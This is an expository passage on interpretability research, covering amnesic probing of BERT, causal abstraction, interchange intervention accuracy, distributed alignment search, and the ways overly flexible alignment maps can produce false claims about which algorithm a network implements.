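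### Information that a model holds but may not use

Even a better measure of decodability does not show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested this by removing a property from BERT's activations and checking whether BERT got worse at predicting words.

They trained a linear classifier with weights W to predict the property, then multiplied the activations by a matrix P chosen so that WP = 0, which removed every direction the classifier relied on. They repeated this with a new classifier each time, until the classifier did hardly better than guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, the layer predicted the right word about 94% of the time. Its accuracy was this high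 because the input included the word it had to predict.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (commonest label), % | Word accuracy after random removal, % | Word accuracy after removing the property, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 (11.4) | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5 (13.2) | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3 (31.8) | 89.7 | 61.9 |
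| Named entity | 133 | 93.5 (86.1) | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1 (59.3) | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1 (58.5) | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Phrase boundaries were easy to decode, but removing them did no harm. Removing grammatical relations did the most damage, even though they had the lowest probe accuracy. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal, although six is a small number for such a test.

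The finding about phrase boundaries covers only the last step of the computation, from the final layer to the predicted word. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, and removing information about where they end lowered it by 1.5, both somewhat more than random removal did. The effect was largest when the information was removed at layers 5 to 7. BERT therefore seems to make some use of phrase boundaries partway through, and the information may be left over at the end.

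A reproduction by Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, casts more doubt on the large effects. It covered grammatical relations and the two versions of part of speech. With the original removal method, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of these three properties. For grammatical relations, for example, word accuracy was 4.7% after random removal and 8.7% after targeted removal. The method had removed so much that nobody could attribute the damage to the targeted property.

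They then tried two more precise methods. Mean projection removes one direction per label, based on the difference between the average activation for that label and the average for the others. LEACE provably removes everything a linear classifier could use. Removing grammatical relations left word accuracy at 79.5% with mean projection and 86.8% with LEACE, compared with about 94% after the matching random removals. So BERT's predictions do depend on this information, but the loss is 7 to 15 points, far below the 87 in the original study.

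Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not retest phrase boundaries because they did not have the data. However, imprecise removal tends to exaggerate an effect, so it is unlikely to explain why no effect was found.

### What a decoding result can settle

A careful decoding result shows that a given type of decoder can recover a property from a given vector, on a given range of inputs, better than it can from suitable baselines. Researchers can establish this for any network with recordable states, and the studies above used much the same procedure on a recurrent network and a transformer. When researchers compare two architectures, each model needs its own control task and untrained baseline, because a linear probe on a longer vector has more weights and so can memorise more. In a state-space model, researchers also have to choose whether to probe the residual stream or the fixed-size state,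 and failing to decode something from one does not show that it is missing from the other.

Negative results are generally weaker. If a probe does no better than chance, we can safely infer that the model cannot use the information only when the probe is at least as capable as the rest of the network. Elazar and colleagues make this inference without that condition, which is too strong for linear probes. In the John-and-Mary example, a linear probe is at chance on a and b, but one neuron in the next layer can make the property readable.

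Accuracy also cannot show that the probe has found the property its labels name. Joshi and colleagues point out that a probe may predict refusal accurately from a layer because an earlier layer encodes some other concept that affects both that layer and the refusal. Similarly, a deception probe could be detecting any difference between the honest and deceptive training examples. Amnesic probing goes further by deleting a property from the activations, but this shows only whether the model needs the property, not what the model would do if the property had a different value.

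## Intervention studies of what a model uses and computes

To learn what a model would do if a property had a different value, researchers set the property to that value and let the model finish its run. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab illustrates this with a small network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, stores the third separately, and then adds it to their sum. For the input (1, 3, 5), the first sum is 4 and the answer is 9. For (4, 5, 6), the first sum is 9. A researcher can run the network on (1, 3, 5) but replace the part of its state that supposedly holds the first sum with the same part from the run on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the network will output 9 + 5 = 14.

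An output of 14 would suggest that this part carries the information the network needs about the first two numbers, although it could hold them separately instead of as a sum. An output of 12 would count against the hypothesis but wouldn't show what the part holds, which could be the first number alone (4 + 3 + 5) or the sum of the last two (1 + 11). Researchers therefore compare the network's outputs with the hypothesis's predictions on many pairs of inputs.

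### What it takes for a network to implement an algorithm

These experiments are based on the theory of causal abstraction, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) state in general form in *Causal Abstraction*. The theory starts from causal models, the sets of variables and rules introduced earlier. A hard intervention replaces some of the rules with constants, which fixes the values of the chosen variables for every input. An interchange intervention is a hard intervention whose constants come from running the same model on another input, called the source. The input that the model is processing during the intervention is called the base.

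A neural network is a causal model whose variables are its activations. The claim that a network implements an algorithm is therefore a claim about how a detailed causal model (the network) relates to a simpler one (the algorithm).

To state the relation, one needs a translation τ from states of the network to states of the algorithm, and a translation ω from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an exact transformation of the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers:

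τ(result of running the network under i) = result of running the algorithm under ω(i)

Running the network with an intervention and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm. This is stricter than matching outputs on ordinary inputs, because the answers must also match when someone has changed the network's internal state.

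Constructive abstraction is a special case in which the researcher sorts the network's variables into non-overlapping groups, one for each variable in the algorithm, and ignores the rest. The translation uses a separate map for each group to turn the group's activations into a value of the matching variable. *Causal Abstraction* shows that one can build any such translation from three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and treating different values as the same.

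### A network that compares two pairs

Geiger and colleagues illustrate these ideas with a task from psychology. A participant sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the relation within each pair, same or different, is alike for both pairs. The correct answer is "false" for two identical diamonds followed by a happy and a sad face, and "true" for two pairs that each contain different objects. Humans and chimpanzees can learn the task, but pigeons have not succeeded at it. Some researchers argued that the task requires an architecture that manipulates symbols, and that neural networks would not generalise correctly.

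The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables:

B₁ = 1 if x₁ = x₂, otherwise 0
B₂ = 1 if x₃ = x₄, otherwise 0
answer = "true" if B₁ = B₂, otherwise "false"

Geiger and colleagues then build a small network by hand that implements it. The four inputs are 0 or 1. The first hidden layer has four neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄)
h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

The second hidden layer also has four:

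k₁ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)
k₂ = max(0, h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂)
k₃ = h₁ + h₂
k₄ = h₃ + h₄

The output is y = max(0, k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄). The answer is "true" if y is 0 and "false" if y is greater than 0.

The proposed translation matches B₁ with h₁ and h₂. B₁ is 1 if h₁ and h₂ are equal, which happens only when both are 0. The translation matches B₂ with h₃ and h₄ in the same way and ignores the second hidden layer.

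One can check a single interchange intervention by hand. The base input is (0, 0, 1, 0), where the values in the first pair are equal and those in the second pair differ. The source input is (1, 0, 0, 0), where the values in the first pair differ.

| Run | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Total before the final max | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0.01 | False |
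| Source | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.01 | False |
| Base, with h₁ and h₂ from the source | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | −1.98 | True |

The algorithm gives the same result. In the base run, B₁ is 1 and B₂ is 0. When B₁ takes its value from the source run, both variables are 0 and the answer becomes "true". Both ordinary runs end in "false", so the swap cannot have simply copied the source's answer into the base run.

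Some copies of the paper omit the minus signs in the output rule and show the last two weights as 0.99 instead of −0.99. With those weights, the altered run would total 1.98 and the output would be "false". The larger version of the network in *Causal Abstraction* also subtracts these two terms. They are unnecessary when the inputs are only 0 or 1, but they matter for other numbers. With the input (3, 0, 1, 0), both pairs differ, one by 3 and the other by 1, so k₁ + k₂ is 2. Subtracting 0.99 × 4 brings the total below zero, and the network correctly outputs "true".

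One successful swap is not enough to establish the translation. Suppose a researcher had matched B₁ with h₁ alone. Taking h₁ from the source above would still change the answer to "true", as the algorithm predicts. But if the source began with (0, 1), h₁ would be 0, so the swap would change nothing and the network would answer "false" where the algorithm predicts "true". The neuron h₁ is 0 for both (0, 0) and (0, 1), so its value alone does not determine B₁.

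### Correct answers with the wrong algorithm

Interchange interventions can also reject an algorithm that gives the right answer on every ordinary input. The published version of *Causal Abstraction*, by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, describes a network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers. It computes max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂ − x₁) and x₁ + x₂, then halves their sum. For inputs 3 and 5, the result is (0 + 2 + 8) / 2 = 5.

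They simplify this network to an algorithm with one yes-or-no variable, which records whether the first number is at least as large as the second. The algorithm outputs the first number if it is and the second if not. They present this as an abstraction of the network, but it seems to fail their own definition. Suppose the base is (3, 5) and the source is (9, 1), and the two difference neurons are set to their source values, 8 and 0. The network then outputs (8 + 0 + 8) / 2 = 8. The matching change to the algorithm sets its variable to yes, so it outputs the first base number, 3.

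The network uses the size of the difference as well as its sign. An algorithm that keeps the difference D and the sum S, and outputs (D + S) / 2, gives 8 after the same swap. The two algorithms give the same output on every ordinary input, so behavioural testing could not tell them apart.

### Measuring how often the algorithm is right

A trained network rarely matches an algorithm perfectly, so researchers need a measure of partial agreement. The usual one is interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

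IIA = swaps where the network and the algorithm give the same output / all swaps tested

If the base and source are always the same input, a swap changes nothing, and IIA is the share of ordinary inputs on which the two outputs agree. When they differ, IIA also tests the internal state. According to the Stanford AI Lab post, a network can have perfect accuracy on a task without having perfect IIA.

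The hand-built equality network shows how to read the scores. Suppose a researcher swaps B₁ for every pairing of the 16 possible bases and 16 possible sources. IIA is 100% with h₁ and h₂ together, and 11/16, or about 69%, with h₁ alone. But a part of the network that had no effect would still score 50%, because the base and source have the same value of B₁ in half the pairs, and the algorithm predicts no change for those. The score for h₁ alone is therefore only about 19 percentage points above this baseline, and an IIA figure means little unless the researcher also reports the baseline.

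A score just below 100% can be interpreted in two ways. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that matches the equality algorithm except on one pair of different objects, which puts the network into the state it normally has for equal objects and leads it to give the wrong answer. One can describe the network as misrepresenting that pair as equal, or as perfectly implementing a slightly different algorithm that has an exception for the pair. They suggest that the first description may explain more because its algorithm is simpler. Someone who always chose the most accurate algorithm would never have grounds to say that a network had represented something incorrectly.

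### Searching for variables that no neuron holds

In the hand-built network, each variable has its own neurons. Geiger and colleagues report that researchers could not match the variables with any groups of neurons in a network trained on the same task. This fits the earlier point that neurons are often the wrong units.

A large model has too many possible groupings of activations to try them all. If a layer has 768 activations and the algorithm has two variables, each activation can belong to one variable, the other or neither, which allows 3⁷⁶⁸ groupings, or about 10³⁶⁶. The Stanford AI Lab post describes using probes and similar tools to guess which groupings are worth testing, but no grouping will work if the variables do not correspond to neurons.

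A small example from *Causal Abstraction* shows what can be done instead. A network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 only if both are 1. In between, it stores them in two neurons after rotating them by 20 degrees:

y₁ = 0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂
y₂ = −0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The output is 1 when 1.28y₁ + 0.60y₂ equals 2, allowing for rounding. This sum undoes the rotation and adds the two inputs.

Suppose the base is (1, 0) and the source is (0, 1), and a researcher wants to replace only the base's second input with the source's. The algorithm then has 1 and 1, so it outputs 1. In the network, replacing y₂ alone gives the state (0.94, 0.94) and a total of 1.77, so the output is 0. If the researcher first rotates both states back, the base becomes (1, 0) and the source becomes (0, 1). Replacing the second coordinate gives (1, 1), which becomes (1.28, 0.60) when rotated forward again. The total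 is now 2 and the output is 1, as predicted. The rotation is needed because the network has both variables but spreads each one across both neurons.

For a trained network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns it:

1. Choose an algorithm and one of its variables, such as B₁.
2. Choose a place in the network, such as the activations at one layer, and a number k of dimensions in which to look for the variable.
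3. Start with an arbitrary rotation R. Run the network on a base and a source, rotate both sets of activations, replace the first k rotated numbers in the base with those from the source, and rotate back.
4. Let the network continue from the altered state, and compare its output with what the algorithm predicts for the same swap.
5. Adjust R by gradient descent so that the predicted output becomes more likely, without changing the network's own weights. Repeat this with many pairs of inputs.
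6. Measure IIA on pairs that played no part in the search.

Step 3 amounts to this calculation, where P keeps the first k numbers and sets the rest to zero:

h(new) = h(base) + RᵀPR(h(source) − h(base))

If k is 1, DAS searches for a single direction, as in the earlier search for the variable that marks the repeated name's position in GPT-2 small. DAS favors a direction only if swapping values along it changes the network's output in the way the algorithm predicts, whereas training a linear probe can favor a direction that the network does not use.

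In the network trained on the equality task, rotating one hidden layer was enough to reveal the algorithm with variables B₁ and B₂. Geiger and colleagues present this as an answer to the earlier doubts about neural networks. The network had no built-in symbols, but training produced the procedure that psychologists had proposed for symbolic reasoning. *Causal Abstraction* also treats the result as practically useful, since looking at the trained weights did not show whether the network used this algorithm.

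Because DAS trains on the result it is looking for, it can also overfit, finding a direction that produces the right outputs only on the training sentences. In GPT-2 small, whose residual-stream vectors have 768 numbers, even a single direction gives the search 767 quantities to adjust. Geiger and colleagues warn that the risk of overfitting grows as the search methods become more powerful. New pairs drawn from the same templates provide an initial test, but inputs of a different kind provide a harder and more informative one.

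Researchers can also use the predicted outputs to train the network. In interchange intervention training, they choose where each variable should be and adjust the network's weights until swaps at those places have the predicted effects, while also training the network on its ordinary task. For example, the three-number adder is trained to answer 9 for (1, 3, 5), and to answer 14 for the same input when the chosen part takes its values from a run on (4, 5, 6). Researchers then don't have to search for the variable, but they must be able to retrain the model, and the method cannot show what the original model did.

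### A price between two limits

Researchers have applied the same approach to large language models. In 2023, Wu and colleagues gave a language model the task of determining whether a price lies between two numbers. A natural algorithm for this task has one variable for whether the price is above the lower limit and another for whether it is below the upper limit, and answers "yes" if both are true.

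To test the first variable, a researcher could use a base with a price of $5 and limits of $3 and $8, where the answer is "yes", and a source with a price of $2 and the same limits. Replacing the base's value for the first variable with the source's value should change the answer to "no". The researcher would learn very little from the same swap if the base price were $9, because that price is above the upper limit and the algorithm predicts "no" whatever the value of the first variable. A test set with many such pairs would produce a high IIA even if the researcher had not found the variable in the model.

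Researchers have more recently tested whether a variable found in this way helps predict what the model will do on inputs that differ from those used to find it. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which the price might be in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. The currency does not affect the comparison, but it could still lead a model to answer wrongly. Huang and colleagues located the causal variables using only linear maps, and found that this helped predict the model's behaviour on such variants, including cases where other prediction methods could fail. Roughly, the model answered correctly when it processed the new input with the algorithm it already used.

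This is stronger support for a proposed algorithm than a high IIA on familiar inputs. It also gives the researcher a reason to expect success or failure on a particular new input before seeing the answer, which the model's past answers cannot provide.

### Other methods as special cases

*Causal Abstraction* argues that many of the field's methods, including several described above, are special cases of this theory. The methods differ in which simple causal model they compare the network to.

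| Method | What researchers do | Causal model for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural testing | Change the input and record the output | Input → output |
| Activation patching and causal mediation analysis | Replace an intermediate state | Input → intermediate state → output |
| Ablation, concept erasure and circuit analysis | Remove part of the state, or a concept | Three variables, two of which affect the third |
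| Distributed alignment search and sparse autoencoders | Describe the activations in new coordinates | Any model whose variables match the new coordinates |

Amnesic probing belongs in the third row. The comparison model represents only whether a property is present, not a procedure that uses its value, so the method shows only whether a model needs the property.

Activation steering also fits the framework, since adding a direction changes the internal state, but it can push activations to values that no real input would produce. An interchange intervention takes its replacement values from real runs, although the combination of old and new values may still be unusual.

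The claim that these methods share one theory is convincing as a matter of definition, and it helps researchers see what each result leaves out. But sharing a theory does not make the methods equally informative, since any network trivially matches a model that consists only of an input and an output with the right rule between them. Sparse autoencoders also fit the theory only approximately, because they reconstruct activations imperfectly, while the theory treats a change of coordinates as one-to-one, with no information lost.

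### Where the architecture comes back in

The definitions don't mention neurons, layers or tokens. Geiger and colleagues note that a Turing machine also counts as a causal model if one treats each cell of its tape at each moment as a variable. *Causal Abstraction* applies the theory to bubble sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly comparing neighbouring items and swapping them if they are in the wrong order. Dropping and merging the intermediate steps leaves a simpler model that relates the original list to the sorted one.

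The theory requires only that one can set a variable independently, so a variable need not be a physical part of the system. For example, one can change the tens digit of 347 without affecting the other digits. Setting two different digits in either order gives the same result, and setting the same digit twice leaves only the second value. Any family of operations that behaves this way can serve as a set of variables. The rotated coordinates in DAS are variables in this sense.

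Applying the theory to an actual network still depends on architecture, because the researcher has to choose which part of the network's internal state to replace. In a transformer, a researcher might replace the residual stream at one word after one layer. Later layers can still get information about earlier words through attention. A recurrent network has no such access to earlier words, so replacing its entire state at one word replaces everything it has stored about the text so far. The two experiments would test different things, even if the researcher described both as "replacing the model's internal state at the last word". To change only the position of a repeated name in the recurrent network, the researcher would have to find the part of the state that encodes that position and replace only that part.

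The researcher also has to decide which maps to allow between activations and variables. Geiger and colleagues show why this choice matters with another circuit for the equality task. In this circuit, component D₁ checks whether the first pair is equal, and component D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. The output copies D₂ and nothing uses D₁, so changing D₁ has no effect on the answer.

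The original algorithm can still describe this circuit. Let B₁ be D₁, and let B₂ be 1 whenever D₁ and D₂ are equal. These variables always have the values the algorithm gives them. But to set B₁ to "equal", a researcher must fix D₁ at 1 and also rewrite the rule for D₂ so that it compares only the second pair. Many people would say that the researcher has put the algorithm into the circuit instead of finding it there.

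Geiger and colleagues accept that the circuit implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, since the translation gives complete control over the variables, but they deny that every implementation is a good explanation. With no limit on the maps, almost any network would implement any algorithm, so most researchers use only linear maps, such as rotations. One justification is that the next layer of a network can easily read out information stored linearly. Researchers have used linear maps to find variables for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and many other tasks. When Geiger and colleagues wrote, they knew of no case where a causal variable in a pretrained large language model had a non-linear representation.

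The evidence from recurrent networks is less favourable. Geiger and colleagues describe work by Csordás and colleagues (2024), who trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks encoded each symbol as the direction of a vector and its position as the vector's order of magnitude. As a simplified example, suppose "A" in first position adds the vector v to the state and "A" in second position adds 0.1v. The sequence "AA" then gives 1.1v, with both symbols on the same line. Swapping values along that line would change both positions at once, so DAS would not find a separate variable for the second symbol, even though the network has stored it.

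A failed search with linear maps is therefore weaker evidence that a variable is absent in a recurrent network than in a transformer, where such maps have a better record. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restrictions on maps to vary with the system and the task, and they would judge a choice of map largely by whether it helps predict behaviour on new inputs. In the equality task, for example, someone who thinks that a child compares two relations can test this by replacing the happy and sad faces with up and down arrows. If the child fails with the arrows, the proposed variable was at best "same expression", not "same".

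## When a functional claim cannot be proved wrong

Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 that if there is no limit on the alignment map, an intervention test can never reject an algorithm that solves the task. Restricting the maps to linear ones can hide variables that a network stores in some other way, and later work found that some false claims pass even with this restriction.

### Why an unrestricted map always succeeds

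The theorem applies to interchange interventions and makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could list them one by one, even if the list never ended. This is true of text and of digital images.
2. No two inputs put the network in the same state at any layer.
3. At every layer, and for every possible answer, there is some state from which the rest of the network gives that answer.
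4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

Sutter and colleagues prove that the second assumption almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights, if one ignores the limited precision of computer arithmetic. The third assumption can fail in theory, because a model with a large vocabulary may have tokens that are not the most likely output for any state, but this seems rare in practice.

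Under these assumptions, every algorithm that solves the task matches the network perfectly under some alignment map. This includes absurd algorithms, such as one for the John-and-Mary task that records whether the first name has an even number of letters, then counts the letters again before answering. It gives the right name if the count agrees with the record and the wrong name otherwise. In an ordinary run the two always agree, so the algorithm is right. But if the base is the usual sentence about John and Mary and the source begins "When Alice and Bob went to the store", swapping the record changes it from even to odd, because "Alice" has five letters. The second count is still even, so the algorithm predicts "John".

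A network that always answers "Mary" in an ordinary run can still match this prediction. For a single layer, the proof works roughly as follows:

1. Give each state that the network reaches on a real input a code, which is a list of numbers as long as the state itself. Choose the codes so that any one number in the list is enough to identify the input. This is possible because there are more real numbers than inputs.
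2. Let the first number stand for the algorithm's variable. It identifies the whole sentence, so one can work out from it whether the first name has an even number of letters.
3. For the swap, take the first number from the source's code and the rest from the base's code. This mixed code does not belong to any real input, so one is still free to choose which network state it stands for.
4. The mixed code identifies both sentences, and therefore also the algorithm's prediction, "John". By the third assumption, some states make the network answer "John". Let the mixed code stand for one of these that is not yet in use.

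When the researcher translates the mixed code back into a network state and lets the run continue, the network outputs "John". The full proof repeats this for each layer, using the spare neurons to carry forward information about earlier variables.

The alignment map in this proof is a lookup table that contains the algorithm's prediction for every pair of inputs. The network contributes only a different state for each input and the ability to produce each answer. A rotation can't act as such a table because it applies one rule to all states, so the researcher can't choose separately what each mixed code stands for.

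The theorem shows only that such a map exists. Finding it could require perfect information about the network, and Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as a form of extreme overfitting. So they also tested whether flexible maps cause problems when researchers must learn them from examples.

### Perfect scores from untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues compared maps that match variables with individual neurons, linear maps, and small reversible neural networks of adjustable size. Their first task was comparing two pairs of objects, using a three-layer network. With linear maps, IIA fell substantially at the third layer, as in earlier work, which suggested that the variables were easiest to find in the earlier layers. This drop disappeared with the reversible networks, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the choice of map. The most complex map reached an IIA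 of over 80% on a network with random weights.

Even flexible maps failed to fit an algorithm that copied the first object into a variable. Its IIA stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, which is what guessing would give in a task with two possible answers. Sutter and colleagues think their reversible networks were too small for this algorithm, since the first object seems to be recoverable from the model's state.

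Sutter and colleagues also tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters from Pythia, a family of transformers that includes copies saved during training. Their algorithm for the John-and-Mary task had one variable, the position of the repeated name, and they intervened at the middle layer. With a reversible network as the map, IIA was 100% for untrained models of every size.

The models with 31 million and 70 million parameters do not learn the task even when fully trained. The map could still align them with the algorithm, although less accurately than it aligned their untrained versions. The accuracy may drop because a small model's states become very similar to one another late in training, which makes the information in them harder to extract.

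The 410-million-parameter model started to learn the task at around training step 3,000. A map built from an eight-layer reversible network gave nearly perfect interchange intervention accuracy at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers achieved this only later in training. Linear maps came close only for the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

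Researchers can check whether a map has learned to do the task itself by running the same search on an untrained copy of the network. The untrained copy has no procedure for finding the repeated name, so if a map scores well on it, the map must be doing the task. For the 410-million-parameter model, the eight-layer map scores about the same on both copies, so its score is no evidence that training produced the algorithm. The linear map scores much higher on the trained copy than on the untrained one.

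Sutter and colleagues find it intuitive that the model stores the variable linearly, but say they cannot justify this conclusion formally. Linear maps also sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

Another check is to test the map on different inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, IIA was low. The near-perfect scores had come from new examples that reused the training names. This test is easy to run and detects memorisation well. Passing it would be weaker evidence if the map were very large, because a large map trained on enough names could presumably learn to detect any repeated name.

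Researchers could also limit the map's complexity, but this revives the unresolved dispute about how complex a probe should be. Sutter and colleagues suggest deciding case by case, using linear maps where there is reason to expect linear storage and trading accuracy against complexity elsewhere. Reporting IIA for several map sizes seems best. In the 410-million-parameter model, simpler maps succeed as training progresses, which is more informative than any single perfect score.

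### Many algorithms for one network

Even if everyone agreed to use linear maps, several algorithms could still fit the same network. This is a problem of identifiability, which is whether the evidence a method allows is enough to single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, and the network that adds three numbers shows how it can arise.

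Suppose the network's state consists of p = x₁ + x₂ and q = x₃, and its output is p + q. For any number c, there is an algorithm with one intermediate variable V:

V = x₁ + x₂ + c·x₃

answer = V + (1 − c)·x₃

If c is 0, the algorithm adds the first two numbers and then the third. If c is 1, it computes the whole sum at once. If c is 2, it adds the third number twice and then subtracts it once. All three versions give the right answer on ordinary inputs. In the network, V equals p + cq, and an invertible linear map can convert the state from p and q to V and q. The table shows what happens when the base is (1, 3, 5), the source is (4, 5, 6) and the researcher swaps V.

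| c | V from the source | Algorithm's prediction | Network's state after the swap | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 + 5 = 14 | p = 9, q = 5 | 14 |
| 1 | 15 | 15 + 0 = 15 | p = 10, q = 5 | 15 |
| 2 | 21 | 21 − 5 = 16 | p = 11, q = 5 | 16 |

The predictions are correct for every value of c and every pair of inputs, so infinitely many algorithms have an IIA of 100% on this network. The experiments can't distinguish between them because each algorithm comes with its own definition of what to replace. Here it seems natural to choose c = 0, since p and q are the numbers the network stores. In a trained network, however, nobody knows in advance which coordinates are natural.

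Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, group coordinates into blocks, one for each concept. They prove that one can recode the values within each block in any reversible way, and then reorder the coordinates, without breaking any abstraction built on those blocks. Every other change of coordinates breaks at least one such abstraction, though it may leave others intact.

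In one example, two variables, x₁ and x₂, are each 0 or 1. We can replace x₁ with y₁, which is 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ and 0 otherwise, and keep x₂ as y₂ without losing any information. But in the new coordinates, setting x₁ to 0 means copying y₂ into y₁ rather than setting one variable to a fixed value. Replacing p with p + cq mixes two blocks in a similar way. A proof that p and q were the adder's true blocks would rule out every value of c except 0.

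Zaghw and colleagues do not prove that a method recovers the right blocks, because their theorem takes the blocks and the concepts they stand for as given. Such proofs exist for some special designs, such as networks that build their output by adding together a separate part for each block. Zaghw and colleagues trained networks of this kind on artificial data and transferred edits from one network to four others, with normalised errors of at most 0.012. They excluded six more networks that reconstructed the data too poorly. Recovering blocks under explicit assumptions and testing such transfers in real neural networks remain open problems.

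### How a linear map can join two unrelated directions

A linear map can also connect things that the network keeps separate. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model that correctly writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. An added neuron is −1 if the subject is masculine and 1 if it is feminine, but it has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect the output. An intervention test should reject the false hypothesis that the subject's gender decides whether the verb is singular or plural.

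In a simplified version, the state has two parts, the gender neuron g and a signal n for grammatical number. The model writes "is" if n is negative and "are" if n is positive. The base prompt is "The man next to the counter" and the source prompt is "The woman next to the counter". The researcher rotates both states by 45 degrees, which makes (g + n)/√2 one of the new coordinates. The researcher then replaces that coordinate in the base state with its value from the source state and rotates the result back.

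| State | g | n | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (man) | −1 | −0.5 | is |
| Source (woman) | 1 | −0.5 | is |
| Base after the swap | 0 | 0.5 | are |

The verb changed, apparently because of the subject's gender, although the model never uses the gender neuron. The swap measured a difference in gender and added half of it to the number signal. *Parasite Features* calls a variable a parasite feature if an alignment map creates it by combining a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that changes the output.

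The formula for swapping one coordinate under a linear map shows why some linear maps are riskier than others:

h(new) = h(base) + [r · (h(source) − h(base))] w

The swap measures the difference between the two states along a direction r and adds it to the base along a direction w. With a rotation, r and w are the same. In the example, this limits the change in n to 1, half the difference in gender. If singular subjects had n = −5, no rotation could produce "are" in this way. With other invertible linear maps, r and w can differ as long as r · w = 1. For example, with r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 4), the swap measures only the difference in gender, which is 2, and adds 4 × 2 = 8 to n. This raises n from −5 to 3, so the model outputs "are".

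*Parasite Features* includes a proof that an invertible linear map can always do this if the two directions exist, do not coincide and meet one further condition:

gap / spread > (reach + threshold) / (2 × separation)

On the left, gap is the smallest distance from any state to the point where the output changes, and spread is the largest difference between inputs of the same class along the direction that separates the classes. On the right, reach is the furthest any state lies along the output direction, threshold is how far along that direction a state must be to determine the output, and separation is the minimum distance of each class from the midpoint between the classes. The swap multiplies differences between inputs by a factor. The condition ensures that some factor is both large enough to change the output when the classes differ and small enough to leave it unchanged when they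 are the same. A similar theorem holds for rotations, under stricter conditions.

This resembles the "interpretability illusion" mentioned earlier, from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, which involves two directions. One separates the inputs, but later layers ignore it. The other is dormant, so it stays at zero on ordinary inputs but would change the output if the state were pushed along it. Swapping values along a direction between the two pushes the state along the dormant one, which changes the output. The published reply argued that this need not be a mistake, because a genuine variable may lie along a direction that later layers partly ignore.

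That reply works to some extent against the original illusion, but less well against parasite features. A parasite feature joins two directions that can both be active on ordinary inputs. The objection is that the model does not connect them, which is hard to show. *Parasite Features* offers two signs that directions are unrelated. One is that moving along the first does not affect how the second changes the output. The other comes from knowledge of the subject matter. In English, for example, a subject's gender does not influence the number of its verb. Linguistic theory can therefore rule out some algorithms before anyone tests them, but it is less helpful when the proposed algorithm is plausible.

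### A carry that can add seven

*Parasite Features* reports both kinds of case in real models. The maps in its experiments were rotations followed by a linear map on two of the rotated coordinates, so they were only slightly more flexible than rotations.

In the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, such a map made the subject's gender control the verb's number. Rotations alone had a weaker effect. This result is unlikely to mislead anyone, because in an ordinary run the model still prefers "is" after "The woman next to the counter", which contradicts the gender rule.

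The other case was two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B, which gets more than 99% of such sums right. *MIB* had proposed that a model might add the ones digits, record whether there is a 1 to carry, and use that to work out the tens digit. There is a carry in 27 + 64 = 91 but not in 18 + 11 = 29, so if researchers replace the first sum's carry value with the second's, the model should answer 81. Rotations had failed to find this variable, but the slightly more flexible map produced the predicted answers with high accuracy at layer 20. A researcher could easily have reported that the map had found the carry.

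Several further tests suggest that it was a parasite feature:

- The same kind of map could also use the carry to raise or lower the answer by any number from 1 to 9, with an accuracy of at least 96.6% each time. The rules of addition explain why a carry would add ten, but not why it would add seven.
- Removing the two dimensions that the map had found reduced accuracy on ordinary sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. This is not conclusive, because other parts of the model may have compensated.
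- When the researchers moved states to different points in these two dimensions, the output changed along one diagonal, while sums with and without a carry were separated along the other. In a comparison case, where the subject's number really does determine the verb, each group of sentences already lay in the region that produced its own verb form.

The test with numbers other than ten is the most convincing of these. It is a kind of control task for interventions, because it keeps the network, the layer and the type of map the same but tests for an effect that there is no reason to expect from the model. It does not show that Llama has no carry variable, since the model could store one non-linearly.

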